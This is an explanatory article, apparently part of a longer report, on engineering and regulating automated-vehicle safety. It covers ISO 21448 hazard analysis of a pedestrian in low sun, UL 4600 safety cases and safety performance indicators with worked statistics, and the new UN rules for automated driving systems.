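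|---|---|---|
| **Not hazardous** | Area 1: the car handles a clear day well | Area 4: an odd scene that the car would handle safely anyway |
| **Hazardous** | Area 2: low sun hides a pedestrian | Area 3: a dangerous scene that nobody has thought of |

Engineers try to shrink both hazardous areas. They can move a scenario from Area 2 to Area 1 by improving the car, and from Area 3 to Area 2 by discovering it. ISO's clauses arrange the work as a loop:

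1. Specify the function and design the system.
2. Identify the hazards and decide how much risk is acceptable.
3. Look for functional insufficiencies and triggering conditions, and judge whether the car's response to them is acceptable.
4. If it is not, change the design or restrict its use, update the specification and repeat the analysis.
5. Test the known hazardous scenarios, then look for unknown ones and estimate the remaining risk.
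6. Decide whether to release the system, and keep watching it on the road.

Step 4 leads back to the start because a fix can create a new hazard, as Waymo's rule about priority vehicles eventually did around school buses.

### Low sun and a pedestrian

The table shows one illustrative row of such an analysis for the example car from the simulation section, which needs 23 metres to stop from 50 km/h.

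| Step | Entry |
|---|---|
| Intended function | Brake for a pedestrian in the car's path |
| Functional insufficiency | The camera records little detail near the sun, and the network had few training images of people in glare |
| Triggering condition | The sun is low and straight ahead as a woman steps into the road in front of it |
| Output insufficiency | The detector reports her at 15 metres instead of 40 |
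| Hazardous behaviour | The car holds its speed for 25 metres in which it should have reacted |
| Possible harm | The car hits her at about 35 km/h |
| Mitigation | Add a sensor that glare does not affect; drive more slowly in glare |
| Test evidence | Detection distance in real low sun, simulated late detections, and track runs with the whole car |

ISO groups possible remedies under headings that include system modification, functional restriction and handing over authority. Adding a lidar would be a system modification. A functional restriction could be a speed limit, such as the 33 km/h calculated earlier for a car that can detect a pedestrian only 15 metres ahead. Handing over to a driver is useless once the woman is 15 metres away, because the car reaches her in about a second.

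The speed limit works only if the software identifies when its detection distance has fallen. That function can also fail, so it needs its own row in the hazard analysis. Another row should cover the risk that a car slowing for glare surprises the driver behind, who is also facing the sun.

Driver assistance adds more conditions to the analysis. ISO describes a car that steers on the motorway while a cabin camera checks that the driver is paying attention. Harm then requires an inattentive driver, a trigger that makes the car steer wrongly and another trigger that makes the cabin camera miss the inattention. If the two triggers were unrelated, the combination would be rare. Low sun could link them by impairing the front camera and prompting drivers to put on sunglasses, which may hide their eyes from the cabin camera.

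### How many test runs the row needs

An acceptance criterion is the limit on tolerable risk, and a validation target is a measurable result that supports the claim that the car stays within that limit. Suppose a company's cars encounter a pedestrian stepping out against low sun once per 100,000 kilometres, and the company will accept one collision of this kind per 100 million kilometres. The car can then collide in at most one in 1,000 of these encounters. By the rule of three, 3,000 varied encounters without a collision would show this with 95% confidence.

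At an estimated one encounter per 100,000 kilometres, it would take 300 million kilometres of driving to meet 3,000 such encounters on the road, whereas a test team could stage them. This is the main practical advantage of hazard analysis over counting miles. But the staged encounters have to resemble the real ones, and 3,000 runs with one dummy on one track would mostly show how the car reacts to that dummy. The estimated encounter rate also needs evidence.

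The acceptable number of collisions is partly a moral choice. ISO defines unreasonable risk as risk judged unacceptable according to society's moral concepts. Abbaspour and colleagues list several principles for deciding what risk is acceptable. One requires the new system to be at least as safe overall as the system it replaces. Another, called a positive risk balance, requires the safety benefits to outweigh any new risks. A third requires risk to be as low as reasonably practicable.

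These principles can lead to different conclusions. A robotaxi fleet with 80% fewer injury crashes than human drivers would probably satisfy the first two, but it would fail the third if a cheap sun shield over the camera would prevent some of the remaining crashes and the company had not fitted one.

### When a low rating hides a hazard

Abbaspour and colleagues at the chipmaker Qualcomm argue that a component rated QM under ISO 26262 can still cause harm, contrary to what some engineers assume. They consider the assumption especially mistaken for learned perception. In their example, a driver-assistance feature lets people take their hands off the wheel on motorways. Its perception software misidentifies an ordinary road beside the motorway as the motorway, so the car offers the feature on a road where it should not be used. The driver accepts, and the car computes a wrong path and leaves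 its lane.

In the analysis, the unintended activation is graded S2 for severity, E2 for exposure and C2 for controllability. These total 6, which gives a rating of QM, so ISO 26262 requires no special measures. The analysis also treats the driver as responsible for activating the feature in the right place. ISO 21448 still requires an assessment of the remaining risk, because severity and controllability are both above zero.

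The example is constructed, and Abbaspour and colleagues assume that the remaining risk is too high. It shows that a component rated QM can still cause a hazard, but not how often this happens. The rating also depends on judgement. If drivers with their hands off the wheel find the car difficult to control, the grade becomes C3, the total rises to 7 and the component is no longer QM. A critic could add that almost anything that helps to steer a car has some severity and some controllability problem, so the test under ISO 21448 excludes very little. That is tolerable if the next step is a brief estimate of the risk, but it creates a lot of work if every component needs a full study.

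They also show how to turn the hazard into requirements for the perception software. One requirement is that the software classify the road correctly at least 99% of the time, with no more than one false classification in ten hours. If it classifies the road five times a second, it makes 180,000 classifications in ten hours, and a 1% error rate would mean 1,800 errors. The 99% limit is therefore redundant unless the two limits measure different things.

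Abbaspour and colleagues give one undesired event per million kilometres as an example of an overall target. At 100 km/h, one false classification in ten hours equals one per 1,000 kilometres. The driver and the rest of the car would then have to keep 999 out of 1,000 false classifications from becoming undesired events. The researchers call their requirements a proof of concept and would tighten them if tests showed too much risk, and this arithmetic suggests they would need to.

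### Fourteen concerns about deep learning

In the low-sun row, "the network had few training images of people in glare" is only one possible reason for the missed detection. Abrecht and colleagues call such a reason a safety concern, meaning a source of functional insufficiencies in a neural network. An earlier paper that two of them co-wrote listed nine concerns, and discussions with safety experts led to the current fourteen. The last column below applies them to low sun:

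| Source | Safety concerns | Example in low sun |
|---|---|---|
| Open world | Conditions too complex to specify; gaps in coverage; changes over time | "Low sun" includes countless combinations of angle, haze and wet road |
| Data | Overlap between training and test data; poor labels; biases; data unlike what the car will record | The training images come from a camera that handles glare differently |
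| Network | Side effects of training choices; unreliable uncertainty; brittleness; incomprehensibility | A slight change in the sun's angle makes the detection disappear |
| Evaluation | Intention, specification and result do not match; scores ignore danger; rare cases remain untested | Thousands of easy midday images hide poor results at sunset |

Poor labels can hide the failures engineers are looking for. If the people who label the images can't see a pedestrian in the glare, they will leave her out, and the test will count the detector as correct when it misses her too. Lidar recorded at the same moment could show where she was.

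Overlap between training and test data also inflates test results. Consecutive video frames are almost identical, so a network trained on one frame and tested on the next has effectively been trained on its test data. Cityscapes, a collection of street images, avoids this overlap by putting all the images from a given city in only one of the sets.

Separating concerns from symptoms is useful because the same symptom, such as a missed pedestrian, may have different causes that need different remedies. More training images of wheelchair users may help a network that has never learned what a wheelchair looks like, but glare may call for a better camera. An error may also be harmless, as when the network mistakes an unfamiliar stop sign for another sign that also requires stopping.

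The catalogue helps a team check whether it has overlooked a cause. It does not rank the concerns or show how much each contributes to crashes, and several overlap. Abrecht and colleagues accept the overlap because one remedy can then address several concerns.

### What ISO/PAS 8800 adds

ISO/PAS 8800 (2024), part of ISO's *Road vehicles* series, extends both older standards to machine learning. It is a publicly available specification (PAS), a step short of a full international standard. It provides a model of how errors arise in AI systems and a safety life cycle that runs from requirements to operation. Hazard analysis is still done under the older standards, so engineers would still write the low-sun row under ISO 21448 and then use ISO/PAS 8800 to derive the network's requirements from that row.

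Much of that concerns data. The specification treats a dataset as something engineers design, check and maintain, with its own requirements and safety analysis. Abbaspour and colleagues stress two-way traceability between each safety requirement and the data that support it. For the low-sun row, a team might require labelled pedestrians at several sun heights, in light and dark clothing, and a test set from streets absent from the training data. If the network later fails on people in white coats, the team can trace the failure to a missing requirement or to data that did not meet an existing one.

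The specification also covers the time after release. The company collects field data, evaluates new risks and, where necessary, retrains the network, then validates and approves it again before sending it to cars.

ISO states that it cannot give detailed requirements for reaching an acceptably low risk, because uses of AI vary widely and the technology changes fast. It therefore gives no figure for how many low-sun images are enough. A team has to argue for its own figure in a safety case, which is a structured argument backed by evidence.

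### UL 4600 and the missing driver

UL 4600, an American standard for evaluating that argument, assumes the vehicle operates without human supervision. UL's *Evaluation of Autonomous Products* (2023) covers what people contribute to safety outside normal driving, such as maintenance, and how the vehicle interacts with people who are not operating it, including other road users. Developers also have to consider misuse.

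The hazard analysis for low sun therefore also includes maintenance and human behaviour. A greasy film on the windscreen scatters sunlight and makes glare worse. A human driver would notice the film and wipe the glass, but in a robotaxi depot staff have to do it, on a schedule that the hazard analysis justifies. A garage might fit a replacement windscreen with different optical properties. A pedestrian might look for a nod from the driver, although the car has no driver, and a passenger might undo a seat belt just before the car brakes hard.

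ISO 21448 covers some of these hazards, including foreseeable misuse and remote assistance where it can create a hazard, as when a wrong answer from remote assistance sent a Waymo car past a school bus in Austin. UL 4600 prompts developers to look further beyond the driving function, but UL describes the standard's requirements as necessary and possibly not sufficient, and its lists of prompts as incomplete. Developers have to add whatever is relevant to their own vehicle and its operational design domain (ODD), so working through every prompt does not prove that they have found every hazard.

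### Editions current in December 2026

ISO is revising all three of its documents, but the published editions remain current:

| Document | Current edition | Revision |
|---|---|---|
| ISO 26262 | Second, 2018 | Working draft; comments on the vocabulary part closed in March 2026 |
| ISO 21448 | First, June 2022 | Study of a working draft began in July 2026 |
| ISO/PAS 8800 | First, December 2024 | Marked for revision in February 2026 |
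| UL 4600 | Third, March 2023 | None listed |

ISO also plans a series of standards numbered 8800, with separate parts for vocabulary and general requirements. In June 2026 it began work on *Methods and metrics for evaluating road vehicle AI safety*, which could fill some gaps that the current specification leaves to each company. The third edition of UL 4600 added self-driving trucks, according to UL Standards & Engagement's *Autonomous Trucking Incorporated Into Third Edition of UL 4600* (2023). In November 2026, Highways News' *First international standard for trusted simulation for automated vehicles published* reported a new ISO standard for showing that virtual test results are trustworthy. That standard is relevant to any low-sun row whose test evidence comes from a simulator.

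### Can anyone show that Area 3 is small?

According to Abrecht and colleagues, ISO 21448 requires developers to validate that the risk from unknown scenarios is acceptable. This seems to require measuring something nobody has seen, and critics could argue that it is impossible. Abrecht and colleagues write that nobody can anticipate all rare cases, and by Koopman's heavy-tail argument these cases may carry much of the risk. The sets of known and unknown hazardous scenarios also change with every software release. Waymo's August 2025 update, for example, made stopped school buses an unknown hazard for its cars, which had not had this problem before.

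Defenders can reply that the standard is about risk, so engineers don't have to list the unknown scenarios. They need to know how often new ones turn up and how much harm they do. Statistics offers a way to estimate the frequency, which I. J. Good published in 1953 and credited to Alan Turing. If a fleet has driven *n* miles and met *N₁* kinds of dangerous surprise exactly once, then

rate of surprises of a new kind ≈ N₁/n

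To see why, take a kind of surprise that occurs at a rate *r* per mile. After *n* miles, the chance that the fleet has not yet met it is e^(−rn), so it contributes r·e^(−rn) to the rate of new surprises. The chance that the fleet has met it exactly once is rn·e^(−rn), which is *n* times that contribution. This ratio doesn't depend on *r*, so it still holds when all the kinds are added up.

The method works well on the earlier example of a fleet that meets one dangerous surprise per million miles. If there are 1,000 equally common kinds of surprise, the fleet would have met about 90 of them exactly once after 100 million miles. The method would estimate one new kind of surprise per 1.1 million miles, which is correct. If there are only ten kinds, the fleet would almost certainly have met all of them several times, and the estimate would be zero. Engineers can therefore distinguish many kinds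 of surprise from few without knowing what the unseen kinds are.

The estimate covers only the surprises that the company notices. It also depends on how the company groups them into kinds. *N₁* is large if every lane closure is its own kind, but may be zero if all lane closures are one kind. The world and the software also have to stay much the same while the miles accumulate. The formula ignores severity, so a city-wide blackout counts as much as a scraped kerb.

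The method is weakest before release, when the decision matters most. If a test fleet has driven a million miles without a dangerous surprise, the 95% upper confidence bound on the rate of such surprises is still about three per million miles, by the rule of three.

Another way to defend the approach is to make unknown scenarios less dangerous instead of counting them. For example, slowing down for obstacles that the car cannot identify moves many scenes from Area 3 to Area 4. Such general protections probably improve safety more than adding many more rows to the analysis. However, slowing down was not enough at the flooded road in April 2026.

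ISO's remaining answer is to keep monitoring after release, which Abrecht and colleagues describe as a way to check the earlier estimate and find new risks. They point out that unknown scenarios are a problem for any automated driving system, with or without neural networks. Their point is fair, but it also concedes much of the critics' case, because people on public roads bear the risk while the company learns. The defenders have the better argument for a large fleet with stable software, careful logs and years of driving. For a new system, or an old one in its first snowy winter, nobody has yet shown how to establish, before the cars go on the road, that Area 3 is small.

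## Safety cases and safety performance indicators

A company that deploys automated vehicles does so with gaps in its evidence, because it cannot show in advance that few dangerous scenes remain undiscovered. In a safety case, the company explains why it considers the vehicle safe enough anyway, in a form that others can check. The company makes a claim about the vehicle, argues for it and supports the argument with evidence such as tests and simulations. Engineers usually draw this as a tree, with one broad claim at the top, narrower claims below it and the evidence at the ends of the branches.

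Koopman (2021), in *Automated Vehicle Safety Update for 2021*, splits the example claim "System avoids pedestrians" into narrower claims that the car detects pedestrians, manoeuvres around those it has detected, and stops if it cannot manoeuvre. Splitting the claim helps because no single test covers all of it. A brake test, for example, is good evidence that the car can stop but not that it detects pedestrians.

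### A safety case for avoiding pedestrians

The table gives a slightly larger version for a robotaxi that drives on urban streets at up to 50 km/h, day and night, in rain and low sun. The top claim is that the vehicle avoids pedestrians in its operational design domain (ODD).

| Sub-claim | Evidence | Remaining gap |
|---|---|---|
| The car detects pedestrians early enough to stop | Detection distances, misses and false alarms on labelled recordings from the ODD | Kinds of people missing from the recordings, or whom the labellers overlooked |
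| It also does so in glare, rain and darkness, or drives slowly enough to compensate | Degraded recordings, recordings of real bad weather, track runs | Synthetic fog is a poor guide to real fog, and real recordings are scarce |
| It recognises when its perception is unreliable and slows down | The share of failures that the monitor catches, its false alarms and its delay | A confident miss may trigger no alarm |
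| It brakes or steers in time for any pedestrian it has detected | Brake tests, closed-loop simulation, track runs with a dummy | People who step out inside the stopping distance |

UL 4600 lets developers choose their tests. According to *A Review of Testing Object-Based Environment Perception for Safe Automated Driving* (2021), which examined the voting version of the standard, developers must support a claim of acceptable perception with at least miss and false-alarm rates. They may add other measures, such as the safety-weighted scores tested in simulation.

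A fleet's crash record supports the top claim directly. Waymo's cars had seven pedestrian injury crashes, compared with the 93 predicted by its benchmark. This is stronger evidence that the cars avoid pedestrians than any detection score. But the record covers earlier software releases, and it cannot show which sub-claims are true. For instance, quick braking might have made up for late detection, in which case a release with slightly slower braking would expose the weakness.

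### How the sub-claims depend on each other

Separate evidence for each sub-claim is not enough, because the glare that delays the detector may also make the monitor fail, just as a shared cause can make a camera and a lidar fail together.

The safety case therefore needs a further claim that detection and monitoring rarely fail together. To support this claim, engineers have to run both functions on the same low-sun recordings and count the scenes in which both fail, because separate tests cannot show how often the failures coincide.

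### Measurements tied to a claim

A safety case can become false after release if the software or the streets change. UL 4600 therefore requires safety performance indicators (SPIs). *Towards an Argument Pattern for the Use of Safety Performance Indicators* (Ratiu, Rohlinger and colleagues, 2024), by engineers from the Volkswagen group and two German universities, explains how these work. An SPI compares a measurement with a threshold, and a specific claim in the safety case depends on the result.

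A safety performance indicator sets a threshold for a claim in the safety case. If the case claims that the car detects pedestrians in time, and the rate of late detections passes the threshold, the company has evidence that the claim is false and must respond, even if nobody was hurt. An ordinary performance measure has no required response attached to it, so if a detector's average precision falls from 0.70 to 0.68, nobody has specified what should happen next.

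Breaching an SPI's threshold counts against the claim, but staying within it does not prove the claim, because the SPI may not measure everything that could make the claim false. For example, a car could detect every pedestrian promptly but misjudge where some of them are, which would not affect the count of late detections.

SPIs can cover more than driving. Koopman lists the rate at which cars enter a buffer zone around pedestrians, the rate at which several sensors fail together, and the rate of defects in maintenance and inspection. In the pedestrian example, poor maintenance would matter if it left a greasy film on the windscreen.

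### A month of late detections

One sub-claim might be that the car detects pedestrians early enough to stop. An encounter here means a pedestrian is in or near the car's path and has been in open view for at least a second. A detection is late if it leaves less than half a second before the car has to start reacting. The example car from earlier sections needs 23 metres to stop from 50 km/h and covers another 7 metres in half a second, so a first detection closer than 30 metres is late.

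Suppose the threshold is 5 late detections per 10,000 encounters. To justify it, the company might estimate that one late detection in 5,000 leads to a collision, since most pedestrians stay out of the way. The threshold then corresponds to one collision per 10 million encounters. The estimate needs its own evidence, because if the real figure is one in 500, the same threshold permits ten times as many collisions.

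The following fleet data are invented. A count *x* has an approximate 95% confidence interval of x ± 1.96√x, and the last column gives this interval as a rate.

| Conditions | Encounters | Late detections | Late per 10,000 | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dry daylight | 120,000 | 36 | 3.0 | 2.0 to 4.0 |
| Dry night | 45,000 | 38 | 8.4 | 5.8 to 11.1 |
| Rain or fog | 12,000 | 9 | 7.5 | 2.6 to 12.4 |
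| Low sun | 3,000 | 34 | 113 | 75 to 151 |
| **All** | **180,000** | **117** | **6.5** | **5.3 to 7.7** |

The whole interval for the fleet lies above 5, so chance is unlikely to explain the breach. Low sun accounts for under 2% of the encounters but 29% of the late detections. Without it, the fleet's rate would be 4.7, just below the threshold. A company that tracked only the overall rate could miss a serious problem in low sun if its cars drove mostly in dry daylight, so each condition that the safety case mentions should have its own SPI.

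The company should act on the low-sun result at once. It could limit the cars to 35 km/h whenever they face a low sun, so that a detection would count as late at about 18 metres instead of 30. If that were not enough, it could stop driving at those times. Ratiu and colleagues describe a similar range of responses, from lower speeds to geographical limits to grounding the fleet. Meanwhile, engineers would also look for the cause of the night-time breach and correct the safety case.

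After a software fix, the count for the new release restarts at zero because UL 4600 requires developers to link SPI data to the configuration that produced them. By the rule of three, with 3,000 low-sun encounters a month, the fleet would need two months without a late detection to show that the rate is below 5 per 10,000. The speed limit can stay in place during that time, because engineers can calculate from the recorded detection distances whether each detection would have been late at 50 km/h.

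The rain and fog result is harder to act on. Its interval runs from well below the threshold to well above it, so the data neither support nor refute the claim. A company that acts only when the whole interval is above the threshold will rarely act on rare conditions. If it acts whenever the measured rate is above the threshold, it will sometimes respond to chance variation. The choice between these rules should depend on the possible harm. For pedestrians in fog, the second rule seems better, at least for a minor response such as driving more slowly.

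The intervals are also too narrow if late detections cluster. For example, 20 of the 34 late detections in low sun might come from one street that faces the sunset, in which case they would be closer to one independent observation than to 20.

### Leading and lagging indicators

Late detections are a leading indicator, which can reveal a problem before anyone is hurt. Pedestrian injuries are a lagging indicator, which measures harm that has already happened. According to Ratiu and colleagues, UL 4600 does not allow developers to rely on lagging indicators alone.

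A change in the rate of late detections is easier to spot than a change in the rate of injury crashes, because late detections are more frequent. At one pedestrian injury crash per 39 million miles and 50 million miles a quarter, Waymo would expect 1.3 such crashes a quarter, or 2.6 if a new release doubled the risk. But even with no change in risk, three or more crashes would occur in about 14% of quarters, so the company could drive for many months before it was sure the risk had risen. If late detections doubled from 90 a month, the increase would be obvious within weeks.

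A leading indicator is useful only if it is related to harm. The European Commission tested two candidates on recordings of ordinary people driving, which included 1,402 crashes and 5,262 near-crashes. According to GlobalAutoRegs, a website that summarises UN working papers on vehicle rules, the gap to the vehicle ahead had an area under the curve of 0.883 for separating crashes from normal driving, and time to collision had 0.832. A value of 0.883 means that, given one crash and one stretch of normal driving, comparing the two gaps identifies the crash 88% of the time.

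This evidence is encouraging but limited. Cars are usually close to something shortly before they hit it, so recognising a crash is easier than predicting one weeks ahead. The drivers were also human, so the results may not apply to automated cars. If an automated car calculates gaps only to the objects it has detected, it cannot calculate the gap to a pedestrian it has missed, and both measures would look normal until the impact.

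More indicators also bring more false alarms. If a company tracks 200 SPIs and each has a 2.5% chance of a false alarm in any month, it has to investigate an average of five false alarms a month. Ratiu and colleagues suggest watching for an SPI that is breached again before engineers have finished analysing its last breach. When that happens, the safety team can no longer keep up, and the company should restrict the cars immediately.

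### Finding misses that the cars did not notice

If a car detects a pedestrian at 15 metres when it should have detected her at 40, it does not record that the detection was late. Engineers can establish this afterwards by tracing her back through the recording from the point of detection. If the car never detected her, they have no such starting point, but they can rerun the recording through a larger, slower network that can also use later frames, or look for clusters of lidar points that match no reported object.

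People can also label a random sample of recordings. The sample has to be random because recordings that cars upload after hard braking or an alarm mostly contain problems that the software detected. Labelling is slow, and if the cars completely miss one pedestrian in 10,000, people have to label about 30,000 encounters with pedestrians for a 95% chance of finding at least one miss.

Two imperfect searches of the same recordings can give an estimate of what both overlooked. Biologists use the same method to count fish. If the first search finds *a* misses, the second finds *b* and they have *m* in common, then

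total number of misses ≈ a × b / m

Suppose the larger network finds 90 misses, human labellers find 60, and 45 appear on both lists. The labellers found half of the network's 90, so they presumably found half of all misses, which makes the total about 120. The two searches together found 105, leaving about 15 that neither found. The estimate assumes that the searches are independent. If glare hides the same pedestrians from the network and the labellers, the real total is higher.

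Ratiu and colleagues also propose "meta-SPIs", which measure whether the SPIs are working. One counts cases in which a car causes harm without a prior warning from any lower-level SPI. Another counts breaches that continue after the company has responded to them. Waymo's school-bus violations, which continued after the recall, would have counted towards the second.

### Two driving systems as a check on each other

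Comparing two complete driving systems is another way to find misses without labels. In *Continuous Improvement of Driving Automation*, a master's thesis at Delft University of Technology done with the chipmaker NXP, Selva Kumar (2024) ran two research systems in parallel in a simulated car and compared their outputs on routes through six virtual towns.

The thesis presents a small safety case. Its top claim is that the vehicle gets from A to B safely, and four claims below it cover locating the vehicle, detecting objects, predicting their motion and planning a safe path. Ten SPIs support these claims. For detection, they measure whether the two systems agree on the number of objects and on each object's position, size and orientation. The SPIs are based on scores from 0 to 1, with thresholds that trigger further investigation.

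The software then used combinations of SPIs to identify hazardous situations. It found cases in which the car followed another vehicle too closely, another vehicle followed the car too closely, or the two systems reported different positions for the car. It also produced false alarms and missed some hazards, which Selva Kumar attributes partly to weak perception in the two systems and partly to thresholds that needed more tuning. In one scene, the systems' object counts differed because one system had reported objects on the pavement.

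In another scene, both systems missed a bicycle, so comparing their object counts could not reveal the mistake. Disagreement between systems is good evidence that something is wrong, but agreement is only weak evidence that a detection claim is true. The thesis treats agreement as support for accuracy, which overstates the evidence unless the systems have different sensors and training data.

One of the planning SPIs has a different weakness, in that it gives better scores for smooth acceleration and braking. A car that brakes hard for a child should not count as less safe than one that drives smoothly past her.

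Selva Kumar proposes that a real fleet send its SPI data and hazardous scenes to a central system, where engineers would turn the scenes into simulator files, improve the software and send it back to the cars. The experiments tested the first steps of this loop in simulation, but not whether the complete loop makes a fleet safer.

### When is a vehicle safe enough to release?

A safety case can show that a vehicle meets a target, but someone has to choose the target. The best-known criterion is a positive risk balance, which requires the vehicles to cause less harm overall than human drivers. It is easy to explain, and a fleet that meets it saves lives. But the total can conceal a transfer of risk. Suppose human drivers injure 80 vehicle occupants and 20 pedestrians over some distance, and robotaxis injure 30 of each. Injuries are down by 40% overall, yet pedestrians are 50% worse off. (Waymo's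 record shows no such transfer, as its injury crashes involving pedestrians fell even more than the total.)

Test-driving cannot demonstrate a positive risk balance before release, as Kalra and Paddock concluded. Koopman proposes a "positive trust balance" instead. The developer earns trust through rigorous engineering, as much validation as is practicable and a strong safety culture, then uses feedback from the road to deal with surprises. In later work, Koopman adds that even a fleet with a good average safety record should not shift risk onto vulnerable people or drive in ways that would count as negligent in a human.

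Koopman's constraints are a better guide than the average alone, because a car that drives past a stopped school bus is doing something wrong even if its fleet has few crashes. But they are harder to apply, because an injury rate is a number, whereas outsiders have little to check when a company describes its own safety culture as strong. The two approaches work best together, using the constraints to define what a fleet may never do and the average to judge whether the programme as a whole is worthwhile.

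*Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* (2024) points out that UL 4600 defines a safe vehicle as one whose remaining risk is acceptable according to its safety case, so whoever writes the safety case also decides what "safe" means.

Developers have published their own frameworks. *Waymo's Safety Methodologies and Safety Readiness Determinations* (2020) describes how the company reviews the results of all its safety methods together and applies engineering judgement to the particular ODD before a release. Aurora, which develops self-driving trucks, has published a tree of claims that it updates as new data arrive. Selva Kumar found few technical details about monitoring in Waymo's framework. Aurora's public material covered measures such as following distance and object classification accuracy, but did not make clear whether the company also monitored the internal state of its driving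 software.

These documents show what kinds of evidence the companies consider, but without the thresholds and measured values, outsiders cannot tell whether an SPI is in breach.

### The confirmation-bias objection

Critics such as the safety engineer Nancy Leveson argue that safety cases encourage confirmation bias. People who set out to show that a vehicle is safe will look for evidence that it is and tend to explain away evidence that it isn't. A standard example is the British Nimrod aircraft that caught fire over Afghanistan in 2006, killing all 14 people on board. It had a safety case, but an official review found that the people who prepared it had assumed the aircraft was safe anyway and had missed serious hazards.

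The risk is at least as great for perception, because developers have many scores to choose from. A team can report the detection rate at the threshold that makes its system look best, or test in synthetic fog that happens to suit its detector.

Defenders reply that engineers can build the search for contrary evidence into the safety case. Ratiu and colleagues write a "challenge claim" against each important claim. For example, they challenge the claim that the leading indicators give enough warning with the claim that the company may be unable to respond before someone is hurt. They then look for evidence that this is happening. SPIs serve the same purpose, since they are meant to detect when a claim is false.

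This reply is sound only if the company fixes its thresholds in advance. In the invented example, a manager who raised the threshold from 5 to 8 after seeing the data would turn a clear breach into a clear pass, because the fleet's interval ends at 7.7. Outside reviewers could object to the change if they had the old threshold on record. The critics are right about safety cases that a company writes and judges alone, but abandoning the structure would leave the bias in place and make the weak points harder to find.

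### What regulators require

New UN rules give outside reviewers a formal role. The Straits Times' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars, says UN* (2026) reports that a UN forum adopted them on 24 June 2026 and that they take effect in January 2027. The two versions are UN Regulation No. 185, for countries that approve vehicles before sale, and Global Technical Regulation No. 26, a template for a wider group that includes the US and China.

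Under both the UN Regulation and the GTR, a manufacturer must show that its automated driving system (ADS) is at least as safe as a competent and careful human driver, according to Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026). This is a higher standard than matching the average driver's safety. The manufacturer must submit a safety case for the authority or its assessor to review, and must keep monitoring the cars in service. It must also show that its simulations, track tests and road tests are credible, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE GRVA adopts draft global regulation on automated driving systems*. A developer that relies on synthetic fog would presumably need evidence that it affects the detector as real fog does.

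The rules depend less on fixed pass/fail tests than on the safety case, the manufacturer's safety management and reports on vehicles in use, according to session records in GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026). Manufacturers therefore have to justify their own detection targets. Draft guidance lets them define the careful driver in different ways, without presuming that any one is better. This flexibility suits a fast-changing technology, but two manufacturers could meet the same rule with very different rates of late detection.

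The list of things an automated vehicle should detect is still under discussion. GlobalAutoRegs' *Information on the amendments introduced in the draft* (2026) records a proposal to count animals as road users. Some experts responded by asking whether cars would then have to react to insects.

How these demands apply depends on the country:

- **European Union:** The EU's existing type-approval rule for fully automated vehicles, available on EUR-Lex, combines performance tests with documents showing that the system poses no unreasonable safety risk. Inside Global Tech expects the EU to add the UN regulation to its approval system.
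- **United Kingdom:** The Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires safety principles that aim for at least the safety of careful and competent human drivers. The government planned to bring the full scheme into force in the second half of 2027.
- **United States:** No federal rule requires a safety case. Under the process described in NHTSA's *Notice and Request for Comment* (2026), the US is expected to consider adopting the global regulation but can decline if it explains why.
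- **China:** The industry ministry is drafting mandatory standards for Level 3 and Level 4 systems with more detailed technical requirements than the global regulation, according to Xinhua's *China co-develops first global technical regulation for automated driving systems* (2026).

NHTSA is also planning its own rule, based on objective tests of "behavioral competencies". Its head, Jonathan Morrison, said in Claims Journal's *US Takes Aim at Autonomous Car Mishaps in Safety Rulemaking Push* (2026) that a manufacturer should "know with certainty whether or not the vehicle meets the requirements". Such tests would leave developers less room for argument than a safety case does, and a test with construction cones or a stopped school bus might have revealed failures that Waymo found only on the road. But developers can tune a car to a known test, as some manufacturers did for Euro NCAP tests.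 In July 2026 NHTSA also began collecting comments on voluntary guidance that may include a chapter on safety cases.

There are no international requirements for leading indicators yet. The UN working group has listed them for its second phase, with draft proposals due by January 2029, GlobalAutoRegs reports. The same list includes end-to-end driving models, which Japan considers difficult to assess because their decisions are hard to inspect or reproduce. To count late pedestrian detections in a model that outputs only a driving path, the developer would have to add an output that reports pedestrians or define the SPI by when the car begins to slow down.
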